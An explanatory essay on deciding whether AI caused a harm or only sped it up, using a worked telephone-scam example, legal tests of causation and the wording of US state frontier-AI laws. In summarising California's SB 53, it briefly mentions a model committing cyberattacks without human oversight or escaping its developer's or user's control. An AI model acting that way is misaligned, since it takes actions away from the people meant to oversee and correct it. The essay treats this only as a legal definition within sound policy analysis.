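# Deciding whether AI caused a harm or only sped it up

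## What it means for AI to cause a harm or to speed one up

Attributing a harm to artificial intelligence (AI) means working out how much of that harm would not have happened without it. The question arises because most of the harms that people now blame on AI are much older than AI. Governments spread propaganda, thieves broke into computer networks and swindlers emptied bank accounts long before chatbots could help them. When AI is involved in such a harm today, it may have caused the harm, meaning that nobody would have hurt the victim without it. Or it may have been an accelerant, something that speeds up a process already underway, whether or not it changes the total harm.

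Acceleration is well documented. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI had mostly accelerated or scaled existing methods of cyberattack and had not created new kinds. They left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, partly because better detection could also explain a rise in recorded attacks. Models have become much more capable since the report came out in February 2026, but it is still just as hard to tell whether AI caused a rise in attacks or the rise only happened at the same time.

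### A gang with ten victims a month

Suppose a gang without AI runs 100 telephone scams a month and takes $1,000 from each of 10 victims, for a total of $10,000.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an actor or system could bring about a harm. For the gang, it would go roughly like this. Someone buys a list of telephone numbers. A caller rings each number, poses as the bank, and keeps the victim on the line until they agree to a transfer. An accomplice then moves the money out of the receiving account before the real bank can recall it. With the steps written out, an assessor can see where AI might help, as with the caller's script and perhaps the caller's voice, and where it would help less, as with drawing out the cash. Bengio and colleagues define threat modelling more narrowly, as finding the weak points of an AI model and anticipating how someone could exploit them. The wider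 sense is safer for questions of cause, because an account that starts from the AI model will always include it, even if the harm could happen without it.

Numbers can then go onto the steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe misuse with four quantities: how many actors there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. For the gang, counting by the month, that is one actor, 100 attempts, a chance of one in ten and $1,000. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, fold actors and attempts into a single volume and then subtract:

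harm = volume × chance of success × harm per success

harm that AI adds = harm with AI − harm in the baseline

An assessor measures an AI's effect against a baseline, which is the situation without that AI. The baseline is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had one thing been different. In this case, the gang would have had no AI to use.

Last month's figures are often the wrong baseline. Suppose the gang starts using a chatbot in June and finds 14 victims, four more than in May. But it also hired another caller in June, who would have brought in three victims with or without the chatbot. The baseline for June is then 13 victims, and the chatbot accounts for one. Unlike May's figure, this baseline can't be looked up, because it describes a June without the chatbot, which never happened. A large part of any assessment goes into estimating it.

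Two more terms describe what AI adds, and people often confuse them. Uplift is how much an AI system improves what an actor can do, compared with the same actor without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds relative to a stated baseline. If the chatbot lets the gang write a script in five minutes instead of an afternoon, the uplift in script writing is big. But the gang needs only one script a month, so it finds its ten victims either way, and the marginal risk is zero.

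Marginal risk also depends on the "stated baseline." In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues measure it against the risk that "existing models or other technologies" already pose. By that standard, a new chatbot no better than last year's adds no marginal risk, even if last year's did a lot of damage. Compared with a world without AI, the same chatbot could add a great deal. The choice between these baselines needs its own justification.

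### Five ways AI can enter

AI can become involved in a scam in at least five ways, and an assessor who sees only the finished scam may not be able to tell them apart.

AI can bring in a new offender. A man who has never cheated anyone, and who speaks the victims' language too badly to try, starts using a chatbot to write and translate for him. He runs 20 scams a month and finds two victims, while the gang carries on as before. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider this effect, which they call access, separately from scale. Bengio and colleagues saw signs of it in data theft. AI's contribution to the general rise looked limited, but some attackers would probably not have attacked without it.

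AI can also let the same people do more harm. The gang makes 200 calls instead of 100 and finds 20 victims instead of 10. A better script that won over 20 people in every 100 calls would also give the gang 10 extra victims, though by raising its chance of success rather than the number of calls.

Or the number of victims stays at ten, but each loses more. The gang uses AI to search its victims' online posts, works out how much they can afford, and takes $1,500 from each.

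AI can also bring about the same harm sooner. Suppose the gang can get only 100 telephone numbers a month. Calling them all used to take until the 30th, but with AI making the calls the gang finishes by the 10th. By the end of the month there are ten victims, with or without AI. An assessor who stopped counting on the 10th would find ten victims against three or four in the baseline and report that AI had tripled the harm. The result depends on the time horizon, the period over which the assessment counts harms, and a claim that leaves it out is hard to check.

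Finally, AI can replace another tool without changing the harm. The gang used to buy its scripts from another criminal and now gets them from a chatbot. The gang calls the same people as often as before and takes as much money.

| How AI enters | Victims in the month | Total loss | AI-involved loss | AI-attributable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 10 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| A new offender | 12 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
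| More harm from the same people | 20 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Worse harm per victim | 10 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| The same harm sooner | 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| The same harm with a different tool | 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

A harm is AI-involved if someone used AI at some step, whether or not AI made a difference. The AI-attributable part is the part that would not have occurred in the baseline over the stated period. The headline "AI was used in scams" would be true of every row of the table except the top one, but only three of those five rows have a higher total than the baseline.

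The rows cannot even be ranked by how much harm needed AI using the AI-involved figure. The new offender has by far the smallest figure, $2,000, but all of it needed AI, while none of the $10,000 for the gang that changed its script supplier did.

Real cases mix the routes. If the gang doubles its calls and also takes $1,500 from each victim, its monthly take goes from $10,000 to $30,000. The extra calls alone would have added $10,000 and the larger thefts alone $5,000, so the remaining $5,000 required both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides such joint effects using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among its contributors. The calculation uses logarithms because the factors multiply. This method would attribute about 63% of the gang's increase to the extra calls and 37% to the larger thefts. In the paper's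 cyberattack models, none of the four main risk factors was the clear driver of total risk. This is weak evidence about real attacks, because the attacks were modelled, but it counts against assuming that AI increases risk mainly through volume.

The subtraction can also give a negative result, meaning that AI reduced harm overall. Banks use AI too, so a baseline without AI removes their AI fraud detection as well as the gang's chatbot. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial, and say that finding out will take more modelling and data.

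### Counting the cases with AI in them

Most published figures count harms that involved AI, even if the headline implies that AI caused them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports of online crime from the public, received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that referred to AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, put the losses in those complaints at more than $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion for all complaints. PYMNTS's headline, *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, presents AI as the cause, although the article itself is more careful, describing complaints that "contained references to" AI.

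"Driven" would fit the three rows with higher totals. "References to" fits all five, as well as complaints from victims who wrongly suspected AI. A victim who never noticed that a caller's voice was cloned would have had no reason to mention AI. So $893 million may understate losses from fraud that involved AI, and it probably overstates losses from fraud that needed AI. The size of that overstatement can't be worked out from complaints alone, because they don't show how much fraud would have happened without AI.

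People who keep records of AI incidents tend to define them broadly on purpose. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm (quoted in full in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask only that an AI system "is implicated" in an alleged harm or near harm, and they note that the database does not rule on every claim. That seems right for an archive, because one that required proof of cause would be nearly empty. A rising number of entries therefore shows only a rise in reported harm involving AI.

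One coding scheme in the AI Incident Database goes further by having annotators record separately whether an incident involved an AI system and whether the technology has a direct and clear link to the outcome. A "yes" on the link requires, among other things, that the harm "may not have occurred if the technology acted differently". This is close to a test for AI-attributable harm, but looser. "May" is easy to satisfy, and the test imagines the same AI behaving differently, whereas the gang's real alternative was to have no AI. If the chatbot had refused to write the script, this scam may well not have occurred. The gang would have gone back to its old supplier the same afternoon, but an annotator working from a news report is unlikely to know that.

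### What the answer changes

Suppose the chatbot's maker cuts off everyone in the story, and no other AI takes its place. The new offender gives up, and his two victims keep their money. The gang that had doubled its calls drops from 20 victims to 10, while the gang that had only changed where it got its scripts still finds 10.

Suppose instead that the chatbot stays available, but banks hold suspicious transfers for a day and half of the victims cancel. That halves the losses in every row of the table, including the one with no AI. Restricting a model can remove only the harm that AI added, unless a gang has dismissed its human callers and cannot get them back. Action on the older process can also reduce the harm that would happen without AI. Where AI only speeds a harm up, an assessor who recommends only restricting the model therefore leaves most of the harm in place.

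The case for restricting AI is still strong where a harm can't happen without it. Murray and colleagues point out that if a single capability opens up a whole route to harm, prevention can focus on that capability. But the case depends heavily on the assumption that no other AI will replace the restricted one. In the cases behind OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and some used different companies' models at different stages. Cutting off one model does little to disrupt such an operation, and taking down its websites and accounts might do more.

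AI can increase the total harm even when it only speeds up what attackers already do. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the attackers OpenAI had caught "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. The report is more than a year old and is a company's account of the misuse of its own product. Even if it is accurate, it leaves open how much harm was done in total, because a gang that works twice as fast may rob twice as many people.

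Lukosiute and colleagues put the damage from all cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, so a 20% rise would add $100 billion, enough to reach the level at which some AI companies say they would need stronger safeguards. Making existing methods more efficient could cause that rise without any new kind of attack. They also warn that the data are too patchy to show such an increase directly, so the lack of a visible jump is poor evidence that AI has added nothing.

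### The order of work

Working out what the use of AI contributed to a harm takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. An assessor first states the causal claim exactly, since tests of causation differ and so do the laws that rely on them. The assessor then chooses whether to compare against a world without any AI, without this particular model, or without this developer. The next step is to measure the harm that was already there and estimate what AI adds to it, using trials, expert judgement and risk models. The assessor then asks whether going faster led to more harm within the time horizon or only to earlier harm, as in the example of the gang with 100 telephone numbers.

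Disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud are good test cases for this distinction. All three existed before AI, and AI has sped up parts of each, but the extra speed has changed the outcome only in some cases.

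## Stating the claim: tests of causation and the wording of laws

Two people can agree on every fact about a fraud and still disagree about whether a chatbot caused it, because they mean different things by "cause". An assessor has to pick one meaning before measuring anything. Lawyers and philosophers have developed several tests, mostly in response to cases where an earlier test failed. Such cases are common when criminals use AI.

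### The but-for test

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. The new offender is an easy case. He could not run his scams until a chatbot wrote for him, so the chatbot is a but-for cause of the losses of both his victims.

Courts rely on the but-for test more than on any other. Robertson (2009) breaks it into steps for tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. The court imagines that the defendant had been just careful enough not to be negligent, keeps everything else the same, and decides whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury.

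The phrase "just far enough" matters for AI. Suppose the two victims sue the chatbot's maker for leaving out a filter that catches scam scripts. The court then imagines the same chatbot with the filter, not a world without the chatbot. If the man would have got round the filter by asking for a scene from a play, the missing filter made no difference, even though the chatbot did. Anyone who claims that "AI caused this" therefore has to say what they are imagining to be different.

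The word "probably" causes problems when AI adds a minority of the cases. Suppose a gang finds 14 victims with AI and would have found 10 without it, and nobody can tell which four are extra. For any one victim, the chance that AI made the difference is 4 in 14, or about 29%, which is too low to count as "probably". If all 14 sued separately, they would all lose their cases, although four of them lost money because of AI. A risk assessor is better placed than a court here because they can report four extra victims without knowing who they are.

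The but-for test also counts many things as causes. The first scammer needed a telephone as much as he needed his chatbot. Both are but-for causes of his victims' losses, so each accounts for 100% of them, and the two shares add up to 200%. Showing that a harm would not have happened without AI therefore doesn't show that AI was its main cause.

Under California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot avoid the test by pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still bring evidence about causation, so a maker could argue that the victim would have lost the money anyway.

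### Two fires, one timber yard

In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), a forest fire that the railway had started merged with another of unknown origin, and together they destroyed a man's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable anyway. Under a strict but-for test, the railway would not be liable, because the timber would have burned without its fire. The same reasoning would clear whoever started the other fire, so nobody would count as having caused the loss.

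Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when two causes are present and each is enough to produce it. For example, two gangs might lock a company's files on the same night, one with AI and one without. Without the AI, the company still couldn't work in the morning, because the other gang had locked its files too.

In preemption, one cause acts first and stops the other from acting. The gang that changed its script supplier is an example. It uses the chatbot's script, so the old supplier never writes a script that would have served the same purpose.

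Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed a test meant for both kinds of case. He defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). The assessor collects conditions that were actually present and were together enough for the harm, then removes the suspected cause. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, it was a cause. In the Wisconsin case, the railway's fire, the wind and the dry timber were enough by themselves. The wind and dry timber would not have been enough without the railway's fire, so that fire was a cause. By the same reasoning, the other fire was also a cause.

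*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea behind the NESS test to the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J.L. Mackie. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars thought Wright had improved on Hart and Honoré. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, still argue against the but-for test, which remains dominant in philosophy, law and economics.

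Preemption is harder for the NESS test than overdetermination. The unwritten script is no problem, since it was never an actual condition. But suppose a second gang had already e-mailed the victim, who would have fallen for it on Friday, and the first gang emptied the account on Thursday. The second gang's e-mail and the victim's gullibility were both actual conditions. To show that they weren't enough to cause the loss, the assessor has to add a step, "there is money in the account when the victim replies", and point out that it failed. A threat model with its steps written out makes this easy. One objection is that knowing which steps to write down already requires knowing what caused what. This has some force against NESS as a definition of causation, but it matters less to an assessor who only wants a way of checking.

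The larger drawback for an assessor is that NESS does not measure how much harm a cause added. Under NESS, the chatbot is a cause of the whole $10,000 that the gang took using the chatbot's scripts, even though the gang would have taken $10,000 without them. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* defends contribution as the core sense of causation, and its title names a separate limit for victims who end up no worse off. Assessors can likewise report that the chatbot contributed to ten thefts and, separately, that it added none.

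### Lewis and influence

In 1973, the American philosopher David Lewis explained causation through chains of but-for dependence. He later changed his mind, partly because of preemption. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), he proposed that one event influences another if small changes in whether, when or how the first occurs would change whether, when or how the second occurs. On this account, one event causes another if a chain of such influence links them.

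In the stock example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier or used a heavier rock, the bottle would have broken earlier or into different pieces. Small changes to Billy's throw would not have affected when or how it broke. So Suzy's throw is the cause, even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

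For the gang with two possible suppliers, an assessor can do the same with the scripts. If the chatbot had written that the bank was closing the account, rather than that a thief had got into it, the victims would have heard a different story. Rewriting the old supplier's unsold script would not have changed what any victim heard.

But influence is an easy test to pass. Almost anything slightly affects when or how an event happens, and Lewis had to reply that people ignore influences that are small enough. All five ways AI can enter a scam would pass, including the change of supplier. "AI influenced this fraud" is true of nearly every fraud in which the fraudster used AI for anything that mattered, so it gives a policymaker little to act on.

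### Bringing a harm forward

Everyone dies eventually, so a murderer only ever brings a death forward. If we test causation by asking whether the victim would have died anyway, without specifying when, the answer is always yes, and by that test no killer has ever caused a death.

The obvious repair is to include the date, and say that the victim's death on Tuesday would not have happened without the poison. But the time of death can be made too precise. Lewis described a man who eats a large dinner and then a poisoned pudding. The dinner slows the poison, so he dies slightly later than he would have on an empty stomach. If a death at a different minute is a different death, the dinner is one of its causes, which in 1986 Lewis thought was plainly wrong.

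The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out in the 1980s that people treat hastening and delaying differently. In his example, heavy rain in April soaks a forest that would otherwise have burned in May, and lightning burns it in June. Without the rain there would have been no June fire, but hardly anyone would say that the rain caused a forest fire. If something had dried the forest out and brought a June fire forward to May, most people would call it a cause. L.A. Paul included this asymmetry in a test in 1998: one event causes another if, without it, the other would not have happened or would have happened later. Lewis's later account counts a change in timing in either direction, so it makes the dinner a cause of the man's death, though a slight one.

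Some delayers look like causes, so neither side has it quite right. Suppose a doctor gives a poisoned patient an antidote that saves him that night but destroys his liver over the next month. The antidote delayed his death and also killed him. A hastener or delayer seems to count as a cause if it started or fed the process that did the harm. Most hasteners do this, while most delayers interrupt some other process, which would explain why Bennett's asymmetry, that hasteners are causes and delayers are not, so often feels right.

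An assessor does not need to settle this question if they always state whether the AI sped up or delayed the harm, and by how long. If a bank's AI filter holds up a theft from the 10th to the 12th, the assessor can simply say that the filter delayed the theft by two days, since it would be odd to call the filter a cause of the theft.

In criminal law, how much someone hastened a death hardly matters. At the 1957 trial of the English doctor John Bodkin Adams, whom the jury acquitted, the judge told the jurors that cutting a life short by weeks or months was as much murder as cutting it short by years. Injury law also treats a person who hastens a harm as a cause of it, but the damages depend on how much sooner the harm came.

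In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (New Hampshire, 1932), a boy lost his balance high on a bridge, grabbed an electricity company's wire to save himself and died of the shock. The court reasoned that he was already falling when he touched the wire. If the fall would have killed him, the company had shortened his life only by moments. If he would have survived the fall badly injured, his family could recover damages based on the life he would have had with those injuries, not the life he had before the fall.

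Courts treat illness in a similar way. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a girl developed schizophrenia after a car crash, and there was evidence that she had already been prone to it. The American appeals court held that the crash could still be the legal cause of her illness, but that the chance she would have fallen ill anyway should reduce the award. English courts often base the award on how much earlier the accident brought on the symptoms. If a doctor thinks an accident brought on symptoms from a worn back three years early, the claimant receives damages for those three years.

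Courts don't always apply this discount. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981), a man hurt his back at work in 1973, and in 1976 an unrelated spinal disease would have stopped him working regardless. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made his employer pay for lost earnings only up to the disease. It had earlier refused a similar discount in *Baker v Willoughby*, where a driver injured a man's leg and a robber later shot him in the same leg. The driver had to go on paying as if the shooting had not happened. Courts are understandably reluctant to reduce what one wrongdoer owes because another would have done the harm anyway. A risk assessor can't make that exception. If a second gang would have robbed the same people a day later, the baseline should include that robbery.

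The harm AI does by hastening a loss depends on what the time was worth to the victim. The gang that uses AI to get through its 100 numbers by the 10th instead of the 30th takes $1,000 from each victim up to 20 days sooner. At 5% interest, 20 days' use of $1,000 is worth less than $3. Twenty days would be worth far more if the victim's life were at stake, or if the bank were about to introduce a check that would have stopped the theft.

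### A formula for harm, and its trouble with thieves

In 2022 Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparison into a formula. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The formula compares the action with a chosen default, such as giving a patient no treatment:

harm = sum, over each outcome the default might have had, of (its probability, given what did happen) × (how much better off the person would have been, or zero if no better off)

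Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 20 patients in 100 die. Under treatment 1, all 20 would have died anyway, so the treatment harmed nobody. Under treatment 2, ten of the 20 would have lived without treatment, so the expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient.

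Richens and colleagues prove that the net effect of an action always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Treatment 1 saves 30 patients per 100 and kills none, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10. The net effect is 30 for both, so a trial that only counted deaths could not tell them apart. The same can happen with fraud. If criminals' chatbots add ten victims and banks' AI filters save ten other people, subtracting the baseline number of victims gives zero, though ten people have lost money they would otherwise have kept.

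A related quantity is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a bad outcome would not have happened without the action, given that both happened. For a treated patient who died, it is zero under treatment 1 and one half under treatment 2. It can't be calculated from outcome data alone, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The calculation also requires a model of how the treatment works, which for AI misuse means an account of what the criminal would have done without the AI.

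This formula also fails in cases of preemption. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, the formula gives a harm of zero, because Bob would have lost the clubs even if Alice had done nothing. A second version of the formula, from the same paper, measures harm only along chosen causal paths. It keeps Eve's conduct as it actually was (she stole nothing) and removes Alice's theft. Bob still has his clubs in that comparison, so Alice harmed him.

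They then give two stories with the same causal structure. In one, Alice takes $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Most people think that Alice harmed Bob in the first story but not in the second, and no single version of the formula gives both answers. The authors think that total harm and harm along a particular path are different questions, and that the person asking has to choose between them. This seems honest, though it means the formula can't settle a dispute between people who want different questions answered.

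For the gang that changed suppliers, the chatbot's total harm is zero, but its direct harm, holding fixed that the old supplier wrote nothing, is the full $10,000. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the chatbot needs the total figure. The direct figure suits a court judging a person who knowingly wrote the script, for the same reason that Alice can't defend herself by pointing to Eve.

### What the AI laws count

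Legislators have also had to choose words for causation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with laws on the most powerful models: California, New York and Illinois. The laws in all three now use the phrase "materially contribute".

California's SB 53 set the pattern for other laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model "will materially contribute" to a disaster. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

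New York's governor signed the first version of the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten one on March 27, 2026. The rewritten act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the bill that rewrote it, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has California's definition nearly word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The rewritten New York act and most of the Illinois act take effect on January 1, 2027. These laws may not last in this form, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, as Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September.

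What developers must report depends on the causal wording of these laws. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true is a "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. So a company may have three days to decide whether its model "materially contributed" to a disaster, and the definitions in these laws don't explain that phrase.

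The phrase has a history in injury law. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish steelworker developed a lung disease from dust that came from two kinds of machine, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. He could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that kind. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that dust had made more than a negligible contribution to the disease. American courts don't have to follow the decision, but it fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase, under which something can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway.

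Earlier bills used the phrase "caused or materially enabled". It appears in California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), and in the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, which Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) goes through clause by clause. In ordinary usage, enabling something means making it possible, so it is hard to say that an AI enabled people to do what they could already do.

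The difference shows up if a group gets expert-level help from a model, then releases a poison in June that seriously injures 60 people. The table gives a plain reading of each wording for five versions of this attack. A court could read "enabled" more broadly, as supplying the means that the group happened to use.

| How AI enters | What would have happened without the model | But-for cause, counting to December? | "Materially contribute" | "Caused or materially enabled" |
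|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new offender | No attack | Yes, of all 60 injuries | Yes | Yes |
| More harm from the same people | An attack that injured 20 | Yes, of 40 injuries | Yes | Probably |
| Worse harm per victim | 60 people mildly ill | Yes, of the extra severity | Yes | Probably |
| The same harm sooner | The same attack in September | No | Yes | Unclear |
| The same harm with a different tool | The same attack, with a hired chemist's help | No | Yes | Doubtful |

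SB 53 makes an exception for information that the public could already get, in much the same form, without a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model of any size. New York and Illinois copied this exception. If the group got nothing from the model except what a published textbook contains, none of the five versions counts, not even the one with the new offender. This is strange if he could never have found or understood the textbook on his own. Help that goes beyond information, such as working out why his attempts keep failing, would presumably still count.

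SB 1047 would have treated that offender differently, because its exclusion covered only information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get elsewhere. *My takes on SB 1047* pointed out that many people wrongly took this to cover everything public. But SB 1047 counted any source except the very large models it regulated, so information from a small chatbot would have qualified as available elsewhere. SB 53 doesn't count information from foundation models, which can include small chatbots. The wording of each exclusion in effect sets the baseline for comparison.

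All of this applies only to disasters of the kind and size that the laws specify. SB 53 would not cover a gang of human callers who used a chatbot to write scripts, even if they stole $2 billion, because people were in charge throughout. SB 1047 was broader on cyberattacks: it covered models that gave "precise instructions" to human attackers, and it added up the damage from a series of attacks on critical infrastructure. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. Cybercrime could therefore rise by 20% without a reportable incident, as long as each attack caused less than $1 billion in damage.

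The first version of the RAISE Act had a separate test for harm that came through another person, which was dropped when the definition was rewritten. It required that the developer's activities were "a substantial factor" in the harm, that the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that reasonable design or security measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. This last condition is close to Robertson's corrected conduct. If the group would have hired a chemist as soon as the model refused, a developer could argue that no safeguard would have prevented anything. A 2025 bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly would have used the ordinary terms of injury law, making developers strictly liable for certain injuries "factually and proximately caused" by their models. Factual cause is decided by the but-for test or one of its alternatives.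 Proximate cause excludes consequences too remote to blame on anyone.

### Writing a claim that others can check

An assessor can avoid most of these disputes by not basing the finding on the word "cause". A usable claim has seven parts: the harm, the actor, the model, the baseline, the period, the size of the difference and the level of confidence. A claim about the gang that both began using a chatbot and hired another caller in June would look like this.

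| Part | The gang in June |
|---|---|
| Harm | Money that victims transferred to the gang |
| Actor | This gang, including its new caller |
| Model | The chatbot that wrote its scripts |
| Baseline | The same gang and callers, with scripts from the old supplier |
| Period | June 1 to June 30 |
| Size | One extra victim, $1,000 |
| Confidence | Low: the baseline could be anywhere from 11 to 15 victims |

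The gang found 14 victims, so with a baseline between 11 and 15, the chatbot may have added up to three victims or reduced the total by one. Over June, the chatbot's scripts brought the gang about $1,000 more than its old supplier's would have, with a plausible range from $1,000 less to $3,000 more.

The stated confidence has to apply to the difference the chatbot made. Chat logs could make it certain that the gang used the chatbot but give no evidence of how well the old scripts would have worked. If a report gives "high confidence" without saying in what, readers may take certainty about the chatbot's use as certainty about its effect.

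An assessor can legitimately find that AI only brought a harm forward or that it only replaced another tool. In the first case, the size of AI's effect is a length of time, as in "the gang reached the same ten victims up to 20 days earlier". In the second, the size is zero, and the assessor can add that the chatbot wrote every script.

Someone who doubts the June claim can check its assumptions. They might find the old supplier's other customers and count the victims those scripts brought in, or show that the new caller had a better record than the assessor assumed. If the supplier was arrested in May, the baseline is wrong, and the chatbot may account for all 14 victims.

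## Choosing the comparison: without AI, without this model, or without this developer

The June claim compared the chatbot's scripts with the old supplier's, because the gang would otherwise have used those. A developer about to release a model, or a government considering restricting one, has to choose a baseline for thousands of users who have different alternatives. Several baselines can be reasonable, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same harm.

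### One chatbot, five answers

Suppose scammers in one country take $130 million in the year after a developer releases a new chatbot. The table compares that total with five baselines. The figures are made up, and the example assumes that the assessor knows what would have happened in each case.

| Baseline | Losses in the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | $100 million | $30 million |
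| The best AI of 2023 | $112 million | $18 million |
| The developer's last model | $124 million | $6 million |
| A competitor's model | $129 million | $1 million |
| The trend of earlier years, projected forward | $127 million | $3 million |

The baseline without AI shows what the technology as a whole has added, so it suits a legislature deciding how strictly to regulate the industry. It also doesn't change as new models come out. But no developer can create a world without AI by holding back one release, so $30 million is the wrong figure for judging this chatbot.

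Freezing AI at a past year, such as 2023, shows what progress since then has added. This comparison has the advantage that people remember 2023 and kept records of what criminals did with the tools of the time. The assessor should freeze only the AI, so the baseline is the losses the country would have had this year with 2023's chatbots, not the losses recorded in 2023.

The developer's last model is the easiest comparison, because the developer has both models and can put them through the same tests. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has assessed a new version of a Claude model against the earlier one. The policy brief, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, also lists a "human" baseline, which measures a model against people doing the same task. Comparing the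 new model with the last one doesn't show what would have happened without the new one. If the developer had held the new chatbot back, many scammers would have switched to the competitor's better one, and the country would have lost about $129 million. The $6 million therefore overstates what holding it back would have prevented.

The competitor's model is the direct answer to that question. It also looks like the right baseline for a world without this developer, but the assessor has to decide from what date to remove the developer. The competitor's model would still exist if the developer closed tomorrow, but if the developer had never existed, the competitor might have had nothing to copy and no rival to keep up with, and its model might be a year behind.

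Projecting the trend of earlier years doesn't require a theory of what AI replaced. In the example, losses were $120 million last year and had been rising by $7 million a year, so the projection for this year is $127 million. But if scammers were already using AI in those earlier years, the trend includes AI's effect.

AI companies use trends mainly to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sets a threshold for this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. One way to cross the threshold is for progress to reach double its past rate, with AI plausibly causing much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if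 it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

Comparing outcomes with the trend makes sense for a company watching for a runaway acceleration, but someone assessing harm this way could miss a great deal. Suppose new security checks at banks would have cut scam losses to $90 million, but scammers used AI to get around them and losses stayed on trend at $127 million. AI would have added $37 million in losses that the comparison would not show.

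### Six steps for open models

The idea of marginal risk took hold in AI policy during a dispute over open foundation models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Developers can't recall such a model once people have copied it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging its potential for misuse by what it adds to existing risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists their six steps. If the gang were thinking of using an open model, an assessor would follow them like this:

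1. Specify the threat model, which for the gang is the telephone scam written out step by step.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models: ten victims a month, with scripts from the old supplier.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without open models, such as the bank's power to recall a transfer.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk, for example by comparing how many people fall for the model's scripts and for the supplier's.
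5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. If a one-day hold on transfers stops the new scams as easily as the old ones, the addition matters less.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the old supplier would have stayed in business.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also traced many disagreements to researchers working on different steps of the risk analysis. For example, one researcher might show that a model will explain how to make a poison, and another that a library book explains it too, but neither has measured how much the model adds to the existing risk.

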